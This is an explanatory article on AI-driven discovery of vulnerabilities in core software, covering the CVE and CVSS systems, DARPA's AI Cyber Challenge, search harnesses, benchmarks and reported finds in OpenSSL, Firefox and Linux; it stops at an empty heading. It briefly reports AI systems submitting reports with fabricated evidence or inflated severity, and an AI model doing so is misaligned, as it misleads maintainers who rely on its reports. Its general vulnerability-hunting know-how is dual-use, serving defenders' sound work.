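# AI-discovered vulnerabilities in core software infrastructure and the rise in severe CVEs

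## How software flaws are found, numbered, scored and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading data they have no right to see. Researchers, software makers and governments share a system for reporting these flaws privately, naming them in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), rating their severity and distributing fixes. The catalogue dates from 1999, and the work around it still relies on people at nearly every step. AI systems can now find vulnerabilities in core software infrastructure, the widely shared components, mostly open source, on which much other software depends. The catalogue is also growing fast. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports more than 100,000 new entries that year by mid-November.

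### Vulnerabilities and exploits

Many of the most dangerous vulnerabilities in older software are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the area set aside for the task. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. To check that a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message and get the same message back. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that number against the actual length. Anyone who overstated it received the message plus whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which sometimes included passwords or private encryption keys.

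In a logic flaw, by contrast, the program handles memory correctly, but its code specifies the wrong behavior. Often a permission check is missing. Determinate Systems' *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* (2026), a software vendor's public list of flaws and repair deadlines, includes an example from the database PostgreSQL. Accounts with the narrow permission to copy the database's changes to another server could also make the database load arbitrary files as program code, which let users of those accounts run their own code.

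An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities are much harder to exploit than others. A programmer may see at once that a program writes a few bytes too many and still need weeks to turn that into control of the machine, or never manage it. Attackers prize remote code execution above most other results because it lets them run their own code on a machine over a network. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public and patched but remains on systems that nobody has updated.

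### Shared components and their maintainers

Programmers rarely write their own encryption code, since mistakes in it are easy to make and hard to notice. They include OpenSSL in their programs instead, so the same code runs in web servers, mail servers and office routers. When Heartbleed became public, hundreds of thousands of websites had the flaw, and each operator had to install the fix separately. PHP is also widely shared, because WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia are written in it and every server that hosts such a site has to run it. A flaw in PHP, like those of October 2026, can expose these sites even if their own code is sound. Components also contain other components, so a company may depend on a library that nobody on its staff has heard of.

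Maintainers look after these projects and decide what goes into them. Large companies employ many of the Linux kernel's maintainers, but other projects with millions of users depend on a few volunteers working in the evenings. OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed became public. The CVE Program's notes of a July forum on AI-enabled discovery (2026) record the view of Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, that CVE workflows assume an organisation with a dedicated security team and can be difficult for volunteers to follow.

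### Finding flaws before AI

Before language models, people looked for vulnerabilities mainly by fuzzing, static analysis and reading code. A fuzzer runs a program on many random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016, and fuzzing finds many memory-safety flaws in code that reads files or network messages. It is weak against logic flaws, because a program that sends data to the wrong person does not crash. Static analysis examines source code without running it, for example by tracing whether a number supplied from outside can reach a memory operation unchecked. It covers code that fuzzers seldom reach, but it raises many false alarms and detects only the kinds of mistake for which someone has written a rule. Human reviewers can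 find both memory-safety and logic flaws and can consider what the programmer intended, which neither tool does, but they are few and slow. Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for two years before a Google engineer auditing the code and a Finnish company working on its own testing tools independently found it. The term "AI-discovered vulnerability" means a flaw whose finder publicly credits an AI system with finding it or substantially helping to find it.

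### From private report to installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular open-source image library writes past the end of its memory buffer when it opens certain malformed pictures. Many websites run the library on pictures that strangers upload, so an attacker might take over a server by sending it a file. The researcher reports the flaw to the maintainers at a private security address, with evidence that it is real. This begins a coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher doesn't publicize the flaw until a fix is ready or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. An embargo is the period in which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret.

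A maintainer then triages the report, deciding whether it describes a real vulnerability, an ordinary bug, a duplicate or a mistake. Here that involves reproducing the crash and working out whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. If only the machine's own administrator could trigger it, the maintainer would probably treat it as an ordinary bug. After confirming that the flaw is real, the maintainer writes a patch and a colleague reviews it. The patch may only add a missing length check, but most of the work is looking for the same mistake elsewhere and adapting the fix to older versions still in use. Maintainers sometimes share the patch under embargo with Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which package the library for their own users.

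The flaw also needs a number from the CVE Program, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope, and the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* give each CNA the first opportunity to number flaws within its scope. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a CNA may be a software vendor, an open-source project, a coordination centre, a research group or a company that runs bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. If the image library falls outside every CNA's scope, a CNA of last resort handles the request.

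During the embargo, the identifier is only reserved. The record is published once the CNA adds a description and at least one public reference. If the report later proves mistaken, the CNA marks the record as rejected, but it stays in the list so that readers know it is invalid. The catalogue does not rank flaws. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued at the CVE Program's forum that it exists to solve a naming problem, so that vendors, scanners and system administrators all use the same name for the same flaw.

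Much therefore depends on the CVE programme, which has looked fragile. Its US government funding nearly lapsed in 2025, and critics called the programme a single point of failure (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). CISA has since outlined changes to the programme's governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of its records.

On the agreed day, the maintainers release the repaired version with a security advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the one that fixes the flaw. The CNA publishes the CVE record at about the same time. Attackers can read all of this too, and they can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

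The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NIST's analysts "enrich" records by adding severity scores and lists of affected products, which companies use to check their own systems. Until this year NIST aimed to enrich every CVE. NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer keep up, although it had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. It now prioritises flaws that could have the most widespread impact. It lists the rest without scheduling them for immediate work, though users can email to ask NIST to enrich a particular record. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. As a result, the only official score for a new flaw often comes from the organisation that numbered it, which may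 be the maker of the faulty product. In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

A fix protects no one until the people who run the software install it. Distributors rebuild their packages, makers of products that contain the library issue their own updates, and administrators test and apply them. Owners must first learn that they have the library. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE Program's forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. Administrators cannot install everything at once, and many set their deadlines by severity. Determinate Systems, for example, allows itself 7 days to repair a critical flaw, 15 for a high one, 45 for a medium one and 90 for a low one.

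### Scoring severity

Those four labels come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. Counts of "high-severity" vulnerabilities normally include critical ones, and so cover all scores of 7.0 or above.

Version 3.1 remains in wide use, and its base score follows from a short calculation. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the system, defines eight metrics in the specification. An analyst picks a value for each, and most values carry a fixed weight. For the image-library flaw, on the assumption that an attacker could gain full control of the server, the choices are these:

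| Metric | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | selects the formula |
| Confidentiality impact | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity impact | High | 0.56 |
| Availability impact | High | 0.56 |

Scope is unchanged when the damage stays within whatever the same security authority controls, such as one operating system. Confidentiality, integrity and availability concern, respectively, whether the attacker can read data, alter it, or shut the component down. The analyst combines the three impact weights by multiplying together what each leaves over (1 − 0.56 = 0.44) and subtracting the product from 1:

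Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 9.76. The rules require rounding up to the next tenth, so the flaw scores 9.8, which is critical. If a victim had to open the picture first, the last exploitability weight would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. Heartbleed, one of the most damaging flaws in the history of the web, let attackers read memory but not alter it or stop the server. Two of its three impact weights are therefore zero, and it scores 7.5, which is below critical.

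The constants in the formula come from fitting it to human judgement. FIRST explains that a working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands by judgement, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results roughly matched. The group accepted errors of up to half a point beyond a band's edge, so a combination of metric values that its members considered high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The 7.0 threshold is therefore approximate, as is any count of high-severity flaws that relies on it.

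A base score also leaves out the chance of attack. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Analysts assume that an attacker has already found the flaw, and they score the reasonable worst case across the places where people use the software. If a vendor publishes no details, NIST assigns 10.0. Optional metrics can account for later events. If nobody had written an exploit for the image-library flaw and an official fix existed, the temporal formula would reduce 9.8 to 8.5. However, publishers usually give only the base score, and that is the figure most people see.

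Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaces this arithmetic. FIRST (2023) grouped the possible combinations of metrics, had experts rank the groups by severity, and derived scores from that ranking. If an analyst enters nothing about current threats or the user's environment, the method uses the worst case for both. The bands are unchanged, but the same flaw can score differently under the two versions, which complicates comparisons between years.

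### Lists of exploited vulnerabilities

Because severity is a poor guide to what attackers do, some organisations keep separate lists of flaws with evidence of real attacks. The most influential is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE identifier, if reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it, and if owners can take a clear step to address it, such as installing an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to observe intruders, but scanning for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations do not. The catalogue gives only a minimum count of exploited flaws, because some attacks go unnoticed.

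CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, cited data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. They used half of those within two days of disclosure. CISA (2026) replaced that order in June with one that ranks repairs by four criteria: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four.

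CISA added four flaws to the catalogue on 20 November 2026, and federal agencies had until 23 November to fix them all. Three, in products from VMware, Cisco and Apache, scored 9.8, according to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026). The fourth, in an SAP business portal, scored 6.5. A schedule based on scores, like that of Determinate Systems, would allow 45 days for a medium flaw of that kind.

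## How AI systems search code and confirm a flaw

A language model can do part of a human reviewer's work. It can read a function along with the surrounding names, comments and documentation, infer what the programmer meant the code to do, and look for a case where the code does something else. It can also produce a fluent account of a flaw that does not exist, so builders of AI search systems run the model inside a harness, the software that gives it code, tools, tests and a procedure to follow. Many of those tools are fuzzers, static analysers and debuggers that predate language models.

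Fuzzers struggle most where a program accepts only well-formed input. Random changes almost never produce a valid compressed file or a correctly encoded web address, so the code behind the format check goes untested. A model that has read the check can write a short script to generate input that passes it. Reasoning about the code also helps in places that fuzzers do reach, because running a flawed line doesn't reveal the flaw if the values passing through it happen to be harmless. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of an agent that found a sixteen-year-old flaw in the media library FFmpeg, on a line that fuzzers had executed more than five million times.

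Fuzzing supplies the crash detector, or sanitizer, which is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a program. When a memory error occurs, the sanitizer stops the run and records the location. Without these checks, a program that reads a few bytes too far will often keep running with no visible sign of the error. The sanitizer lets anyone observe the error without relying on the model's assessment of its own finding. Static analysis maps which functions call which and where outside data enters the program. Logic flaws have no comparable detector. A test can show that one user obtained another's file, but someone still has to establish that the program should have denied access.

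### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, built one of the first such systems with Google DeepMind. Their agent, Big Sleep, could browse source code, run programs and inspect them in a debugger. In late 2024 the team reported finding a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a database engine that most phones and browsers contain. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) points out that extensive fuzzing had missed the flaw. SQLite's maintainers fixed it before it reached an official release.

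DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a much larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws with no human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final of August 2025 from the teams' code and the organisers' logs. Seven of the original 42 teams left their systems running for about 143 hours. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had prepared 53 challenges from real C and Java projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, based on old ones, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Some challenges covered a whole codebase, others a single change to it. A system earned points for an input that made the program fail and more for a patch that repaired the flaw, and it lost points for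 inaccurate submissions.

Together the finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA gives the rates as 86% and 68%, which fit the total of 63 planted flaws in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses a total of 70, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues leave out five challenges that the organisers did not score, which may explain the difference. At the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA (2024), teams found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, or 37% and 25%. Models improved between the two rounds, but the organisers also lifted tight restrictions on how teams could run their systems, so better technology does not explain the whole rise.

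The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H, the health research agency that ran the contest with DARPA, reported 18 in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, with twelve in Java projects and six in C projects. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across ten projects. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep searching, and Cybersecurity Dive reported 83 flaws from that effort by March 2026.

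DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task, which is far less than the cost per flaw. In the slides, each failing input, patch, correct verdict on a static-analysis alert, or bundle linking these counts as a success, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Total spending on computing and models was $359,000, according to the slides, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws, excluding salaries. That spending covered patches as well as duplicate searches by seven teams, so a single team working alone might spend less per flaw.

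To learn how much of this needed AI, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same challenges, for up to six hours at a time on 16 processor cores. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to satisfy more complex rules. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models, partly because one team, Fuzzing Brain, found several of the 22 by adding only language models to parallel fuzzing.

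### The stages of a search

Published descriptions of current systems share a rough sequence, although the order varies and many systems repeat steps.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A codebase, or a recent change to it | Files or functions to examine |
| Reading code and history | Source code, documentation, past flaws | Context for the model |
| Proposing a flaw | Code with its context | A finding with a location, an explanation and a claimed severity |
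| Running the program | The finding and a working copy of the software | An input that reproduces the failure, or no result |
| Removing duplicates | Findings from many runs | One finding per underlying mistake |
| Human review | A finding with its evidence | A report to the maintainers, or a rejection |

A large codebase is expensive for a model to read in full, so most systems narrow the target first. DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs that Galea Curmi and Wilde used for their experiments, starts with quick pattern matching and passes on only the files that look more likely to contain a flaw. Files that match none of the patterns never reach the model, so their flaws are missed, as they would be with static rules. Recent code changes are a better guide to where to look. Of the 22 flaws that the contest systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 came from challenges built around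 a single change, although such challenges held fewer than half of all the planted flaws.

The model then needs context about the code's structure, such as the map of function calls, and about its history. In variant analysis, a researcher takes a flaw that someone has already fixed and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Engineers at Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's final, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build a pipeline for this in a day. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet*, which describes its joint programme with OpenAI to review open-source projects, reports that nearly everything the pipeline produced was worth examining.

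A model can wrongly report a vulnerability when it does not know a project's own rules about what counts as an attack. For instance, a library may state that callers must check their input first. A model that has not seen this rule will treat the missing check inside the library as a vulnerability. One maintainer quoted on Trail of Bits's programme page complains that AI-generated reports from outside the programme are typically right that a bug exists and "almost always wrong about the security model of our project." When the engineers gave their models the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains encryption software for Python, false positives fell sharply.

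At the proposal stage, the model writes down a suspected flaw, and it sometimes invents or exaggerates. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that AI-assisted reports range from useful findings to ones with fabricated evidence. Models are particularly weak at judging severity, and Trail of Bits found that without guidance they rate everything as critical. Galinkin recommends having the model judge each CVSS metric against its written definition and then calculating the score with the formula, which works better than asking the model for a score directly. Research that Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented at the same forum found that models are also better at recognising that code is vulnerable than at naming the exact type of weakness.

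A model can look for possible flaws by testing code as well as by reading it. Several encryption libraries implement the same standards, so Trail of Bits had Codex compare their behaviour and treat each relevant difference as a lead. This differential testing uncovered problems including one in how PyCA handles a common encryption method. In another project, the engineers gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, a narrow goal for testing the compression library zlib but did not specify a method. Many experts had already reviewed zlib's source closely. In under a day, the model set up fuzzing, an older testing technique, with test programs for a dozen entry points and starting inputs from zlib's own tests. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its fuzzing specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

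Running the program removes most false findings. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a search of the company's own systems in which agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the affected service. They succeeded with 19.5% of findings, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%. The other 80.5% were not necessarily false, because missing dependencies and configuration differences could keep a test from running properly. OpenAI's engineers had to fix these problems before they could tell whether a flaw had failed to reproduce. Some real flaws presumably remain among the inconclusive results, but their number is unknown.

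The contest logs show how a sound finding can fail this test. One planted flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow, which the usual memory sanitizer does not detect, and only Trail of Bits' system ran a sanitizer that does. A flaw in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines, did not crash the program until the second run, so systems that ran the test only once discarded correct answers. The organisers repeated each test 100 times by default.

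Different runs and different models describe the same flaw in different words, so builders group findings by the underlying mistake. OpenAI identified 37% of its findings as duplicates. Trail of Bits considers removing duplicates the easiest part of sorting findings to automate, especially if the comparison uses the affected lines of code. Automated grouping can still merge distinct flaws or leave duplicates separate. In the contest, the networking tool shadowsocks contained five separate overflows in one long function, and systems that grouped crashes by function merged them into one. Another system produced more than 1,200 failing inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

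Some harnesses have the model review its own findings before a person does. In DeepSec, the model rechecks each finding in a fresh session and labels it true, false, already fixed or uncertain. Galea Curmi and Wilde found this step useful, although models sometimes reject real flaws. DARPA's final included a small test of such judgement, with 13 static-analysis alerts, 8 of them valid. Two teams that relied mainly on a model's verdict judged 10 and 9 of the alerts correctly, compared with the 8 they would have got right by calling every alert valid.

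People make the final decision, and they often overrule the earlier findings. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, recounts that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, of which the project's security team upheld one. The other four were false positives or ordinary bugs. curl is among the most heavily examined programs, so its ratio may be unusually poor. Still, the case illustrates a limit of confirming flaws by running the code. A reproducible crash proves that the program has a bug, but only someone who knows how people use the program can tell whether an attacker gains anything from it.

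### Discovery benchmarks

Discovery is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, gets around this by testing whether an agent can reproduce a specific flaw that is already public. An agent that finds a different real flaw gets no credit, and one whose training data included the advisory may reproduce the answer from memory. Two studies from autumn 2026 were designed to avoid these problems.

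Shi and colleagues tested an agent on a narrower task than finding flaws, one with a definite answer. They fuzzed real C and C++ programs and recorded branches (points where a program takes one path or another) that only a rare input had reached. The agent then received the source code and had to produce an input that took the same branch. The 60 tasks came from 16 programs, and each had a 24-hour limit. The agent worked from the source alone in one version of the test, while in the other it could also submit an attempt and learn how close it had come.

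The best of 15 pairings of model and harness succeeded on 55.0% of tasks with feedback. Across the seven models that ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, feedback raised the average from 19.3% to 36.4%. Without feedback, agents reached the function containing the branch 62.6% of the time but met the branch's exact condition in fewer than a third of those cases. They had less trouble finding their way through a large codebase than working out what values the input had to contain. Feedback helped with both, but more with the values. All seven models come from Chinese developers, so 55.0% is not an upper limit for the strongest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

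Shi and colleagues also let five of the models search 11 programs freely for 12 hours each, starting from the inputs a fuzzer had accumulated in 72 hours. They confirmed 13 distinct bugs in six programs, including SQLite and the Python interpreter. None of the models found anything in OpenSSL or PHP. Researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP in August 2026, so a 12-hour search that finds nothing is weak evidence that code is safe.

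Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 pairings of model and harness on about 150 TypeScript files from a production program. The code's flaws were not public at the time, and the researchers are withholding the program's name while disclosure continues. The searches found 265 distinct security flaws that passed review. The most productive pairing found 60.4% of them over two runs. That figure is an upper limit on its coverage, because the total leaves out any flaw that every pairing missed. Of the 265 flaws, 14.3% were each found by only one model.

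The same model gave different results when run again with nothing changed. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared two runs of each model by dividing the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in either. The ratio ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. Some strong but cheap models found about as many flaws as the most expensive ones for a tenth of the cost, although the expensive ones had low rates of false reports. For defenders, these results favour several searches with different models over one search with the best model. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, has likewise said that successive AI tools kept finding different bugs in his code, according to Garrity.

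### Model, harness or expert knowledge

People who run these searches disagree about what makes them effective. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA argued at the CVE Program's forum that effectiveness depends heavily on the harness, context and workflow, not just the model. AI laboratories emphasise the model more. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that current models find meaningful zero-days in well-tested code without a specialised harness. The security firm Calif, whose researchers found the PHP flaws, emphasises a researcher's knowledge of past bugs in the program being searched.

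Shi and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of the first two claims. The table shows the share of branch tasks each model completed, with a dash where they did not test that model with that harness. Terminus 2 is another general-purpose harness.

| Model | Claude Code, no feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Terminus 2, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 10.0% |
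| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

The choice of harness affected scores about as much as the choice of model. With Claude Code as the harness and feedback switched on, the best and worst models were about 32 percentage points apart. Kimi-K2.6 scored about 31 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code. Models did not always score best in their own maker's harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in Qwen Coder and 30.0% in Claude Code.

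These figures support O'Meara, but they weaken Anthropic's position less than they first appear to. Claude Code is a general coding agent with no special tools for finding vulnerabilities. The low scores in the last column show that an unsuitable harness can severely limit a capable model, but not that a purpose-built security harness would beat a good ordinary one. The strongest model also gained least from feedback, 5 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 gained almost 27. Each of the 60 tasks was attempted only once, and 5 points amounts to three tasks, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

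Galea Curmi and Wilde found the same pattern with a different method. They gave four models a minimal request to look for vulnerabilities, then a detailed request with a map of the program's calls and data flows. They measured yield by weighting each flaw by severity, from 5 for critical down to 2 for low. The detailed request and map raised the yield by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small model, 36% for the mid-tier GLM-5.1, 20% for the cheap but strong Composer-2.5, and 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is within the variation between runs. The effect was in the same direction on a subset of CyberGym tasks.

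Even the minimal version in this experiment ran inside DeepSec, which chose the files, equipped the agent and had the model recheck its findings. The 2% therefore measures the effect of adding instructions and context to a working harness, and doesn't show that frontier models can do without one. The frontier result also comes from only one model and one codebase. GPT-5.5 found barely more flaws with the added context, but it made fewer false reports, which means less work for the people who check them.

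DARPA's final offers rougher evidence on the same point, because every team could buy the leading models at the time and the teams differed mainly in what they built around them. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept running. The second- and third-place systems stopped after the third and fourth of seven phases, respectively. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Trail of Bits chose not to use the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier ones suffice if engineers divide the work well. The organisers released all but one of the Java flaws while most of the systems were still running, and Theori, the team that left the most decisions to the model, had the best discovery score on those flaws. But Theori also lost more points than any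 other team for inaccurate submissions. The ability to run for six days without failing would matter less to a company that can restart a failed search than it did in the contest.

The value of expert knowledge is harder to test. According to Calif's *php2shell* (2026), the firm expected to find nothing critical in PHP because many others, including the AI laboratories, had already searched it with AI. Its researchers then asked questions based on flaws their colleague Stefan Esser had found years earlier, including one from 2004, and had a first result within days. Maintainers in Trail of Bits' programme report similar experiences. One project had already been through a security audit and "countless" AI audits by outsiders, but the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days.

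Experts directed the search in both cases, but the models may also have been newer and the budgets larger than in the earlier attempts. Neither account controls for these differences, so how much the experts contributed is unknown. Trail of Bits also chose which maintainers to quote. Garrity describes a case in which the search needed little expert direction. Naveen Sunkavally found a serious flaw in ActiveMQ, a message-passing server from the Apache Software Foundation, after giving Claude a couple of basic prompts and a running copy of the software for testing. He described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human." He also said that much of what Claude finds on such first passes is not worth reporting, and it takes an expert to decide which findings are.

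A harness may eventually supply knowledge that now comes from an expert. Esser published his 2004 flaw, and a harness can give a model old advisories as easily as source code. Trail of Bits' variant-analysis pipeline already does this with past CVEs. But Calif's researchers also knew which old flaw was worth revisiting in a program with decades of them, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Galea Curmi and Wilde tested whether a model could make that choice unaided.

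## What AI searches of core software have found

Since early 2026, companies that use AI to search core software have published many counts of flaws. Some counts cover possible flaws that a model reported and no one has tested, while others cover flaws that maintainers have accepted and fixed. OpenSSL has one of the clearest records because the project names who found each flaw it fixes.

### OpenSSL

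OpenSSL fixed 23 flaws in three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026. AISLE, a company that builds an automated code analyser, found 20 of them. The largest release, on 27 January 2026, fixed 12 flaws, and AISLE reports that its analyser found all of them, including some that had been in the code for decades. The company had reported them privately over the previous months, so ten have CVE numbers from 2025 and two from 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 numbers, including three from the September release.

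AISLE shares the credit for some flaws. For CVE-2025-11187, a missing check on files that can hold encryption keys, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a third finder from Metadust. The April release fixed seven flaws. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE found five of them and that Anthropic independently found one of those five. AISLE calls all 20 of its finds "zero-days", a term many researchers use for any flaw unknown to the maintainers, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

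These totals include only flaws that OpenSSL accepted, so they do not show how often AISLE's reports were wrong. They are still good evidence of real discoveries, because the people who know the code best had to agree that each one was a vulnerability.

### Browsers and operating systems

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code before the model's release in February. Anthropic's testers gave the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no specialised instructions, and a person validated each flaw. A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described a two-week search of Firefox with the same model.

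The table compares that search with later ones. Mozilla's result with Claude Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. The remaining rows come from OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), published on 22 June.

| Component | Finder and model | Flaws found | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | Mozilla rated 14 high-severity |
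| Firefox 150 | Mozilla, Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | Mozilla fixed all 271 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine | OpenAI | 5 | Fixes for at least 3 |
| Safari | OpenAI | More than 10 | Not stated |
| Linux kernel | OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Hundreds of possible flaws | Working demonstrations for 32 |
| FreeBSD | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI's researchers confirmed 34 |
| OpenBSD | OpenAI | 1 | OpenAI's researchers reproduced it |

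The Firefox results are the strongest, because Mozilla judged and repaired flaws in its own code. The first search found 14 high-severity flaws, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Anthropic says Mythos Preview then led to more than ten times as many fixes as Opus 4.6. A better model may not be the only reason. Mozilla's team had been working "around the clock" with frontier models since February, according to a statement that Garrity quotes, so more labour also went into the later search.

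GPT-5.5 found another Firefox flaw by accident during OpenAI's safety evaluations. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks for prizes. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. If that is right, several contestants had probably found the same flaw.

In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5-Cyber picked out the security-relevant parts of more than 30 million lines of code, flagged possible flaws, and tried to demonstrate them on a running system. Of its 32 successful demonstrations, 24 gave an ordinary user greater control over the machine and eight leaked memory addresses that the kernel keeps secret. A working demonstration is much better evidence than a written finding, but OpenAI does not say how many of the flaws the kernel's maintainers have accepted, and it had produced no demonstration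 for the rest of the "hundreds". The OpenBSD flaw had been in the system for 23 years, even though OpenBSD's developers are known for careful auditing.

Anthropic has also searched the kernel, and its public disclosure dashboard lists two kernel CVEs (Anthropic, 2026). Both are for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Either flaw could let a local user gain greater control. More kernel CVEs may be added, since Anthropic names a flaw on the dashboard only after its disclosure window has closed.

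There is less public detail about Microsoft's products. Microsoft introduced MDASH, its AI system for finding flaws, in May. It cited that month's findings and a test on five years of old cases from one Windows logging component as evidence that the method can scale. Its July update fixed a record 622 flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Microsoft credited AI discovery for the surge, but the article does not include the number that came from MDASH. XBOW, a security firm with its own AI testing system, found CVE-2026-21536, a remote code execution flaw in the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program, an online service that Microsoft hosts and repaired itself. One flaw is not enough to show how often XBOW's searches succeed.

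### Project Glasswing and Patch the Planet

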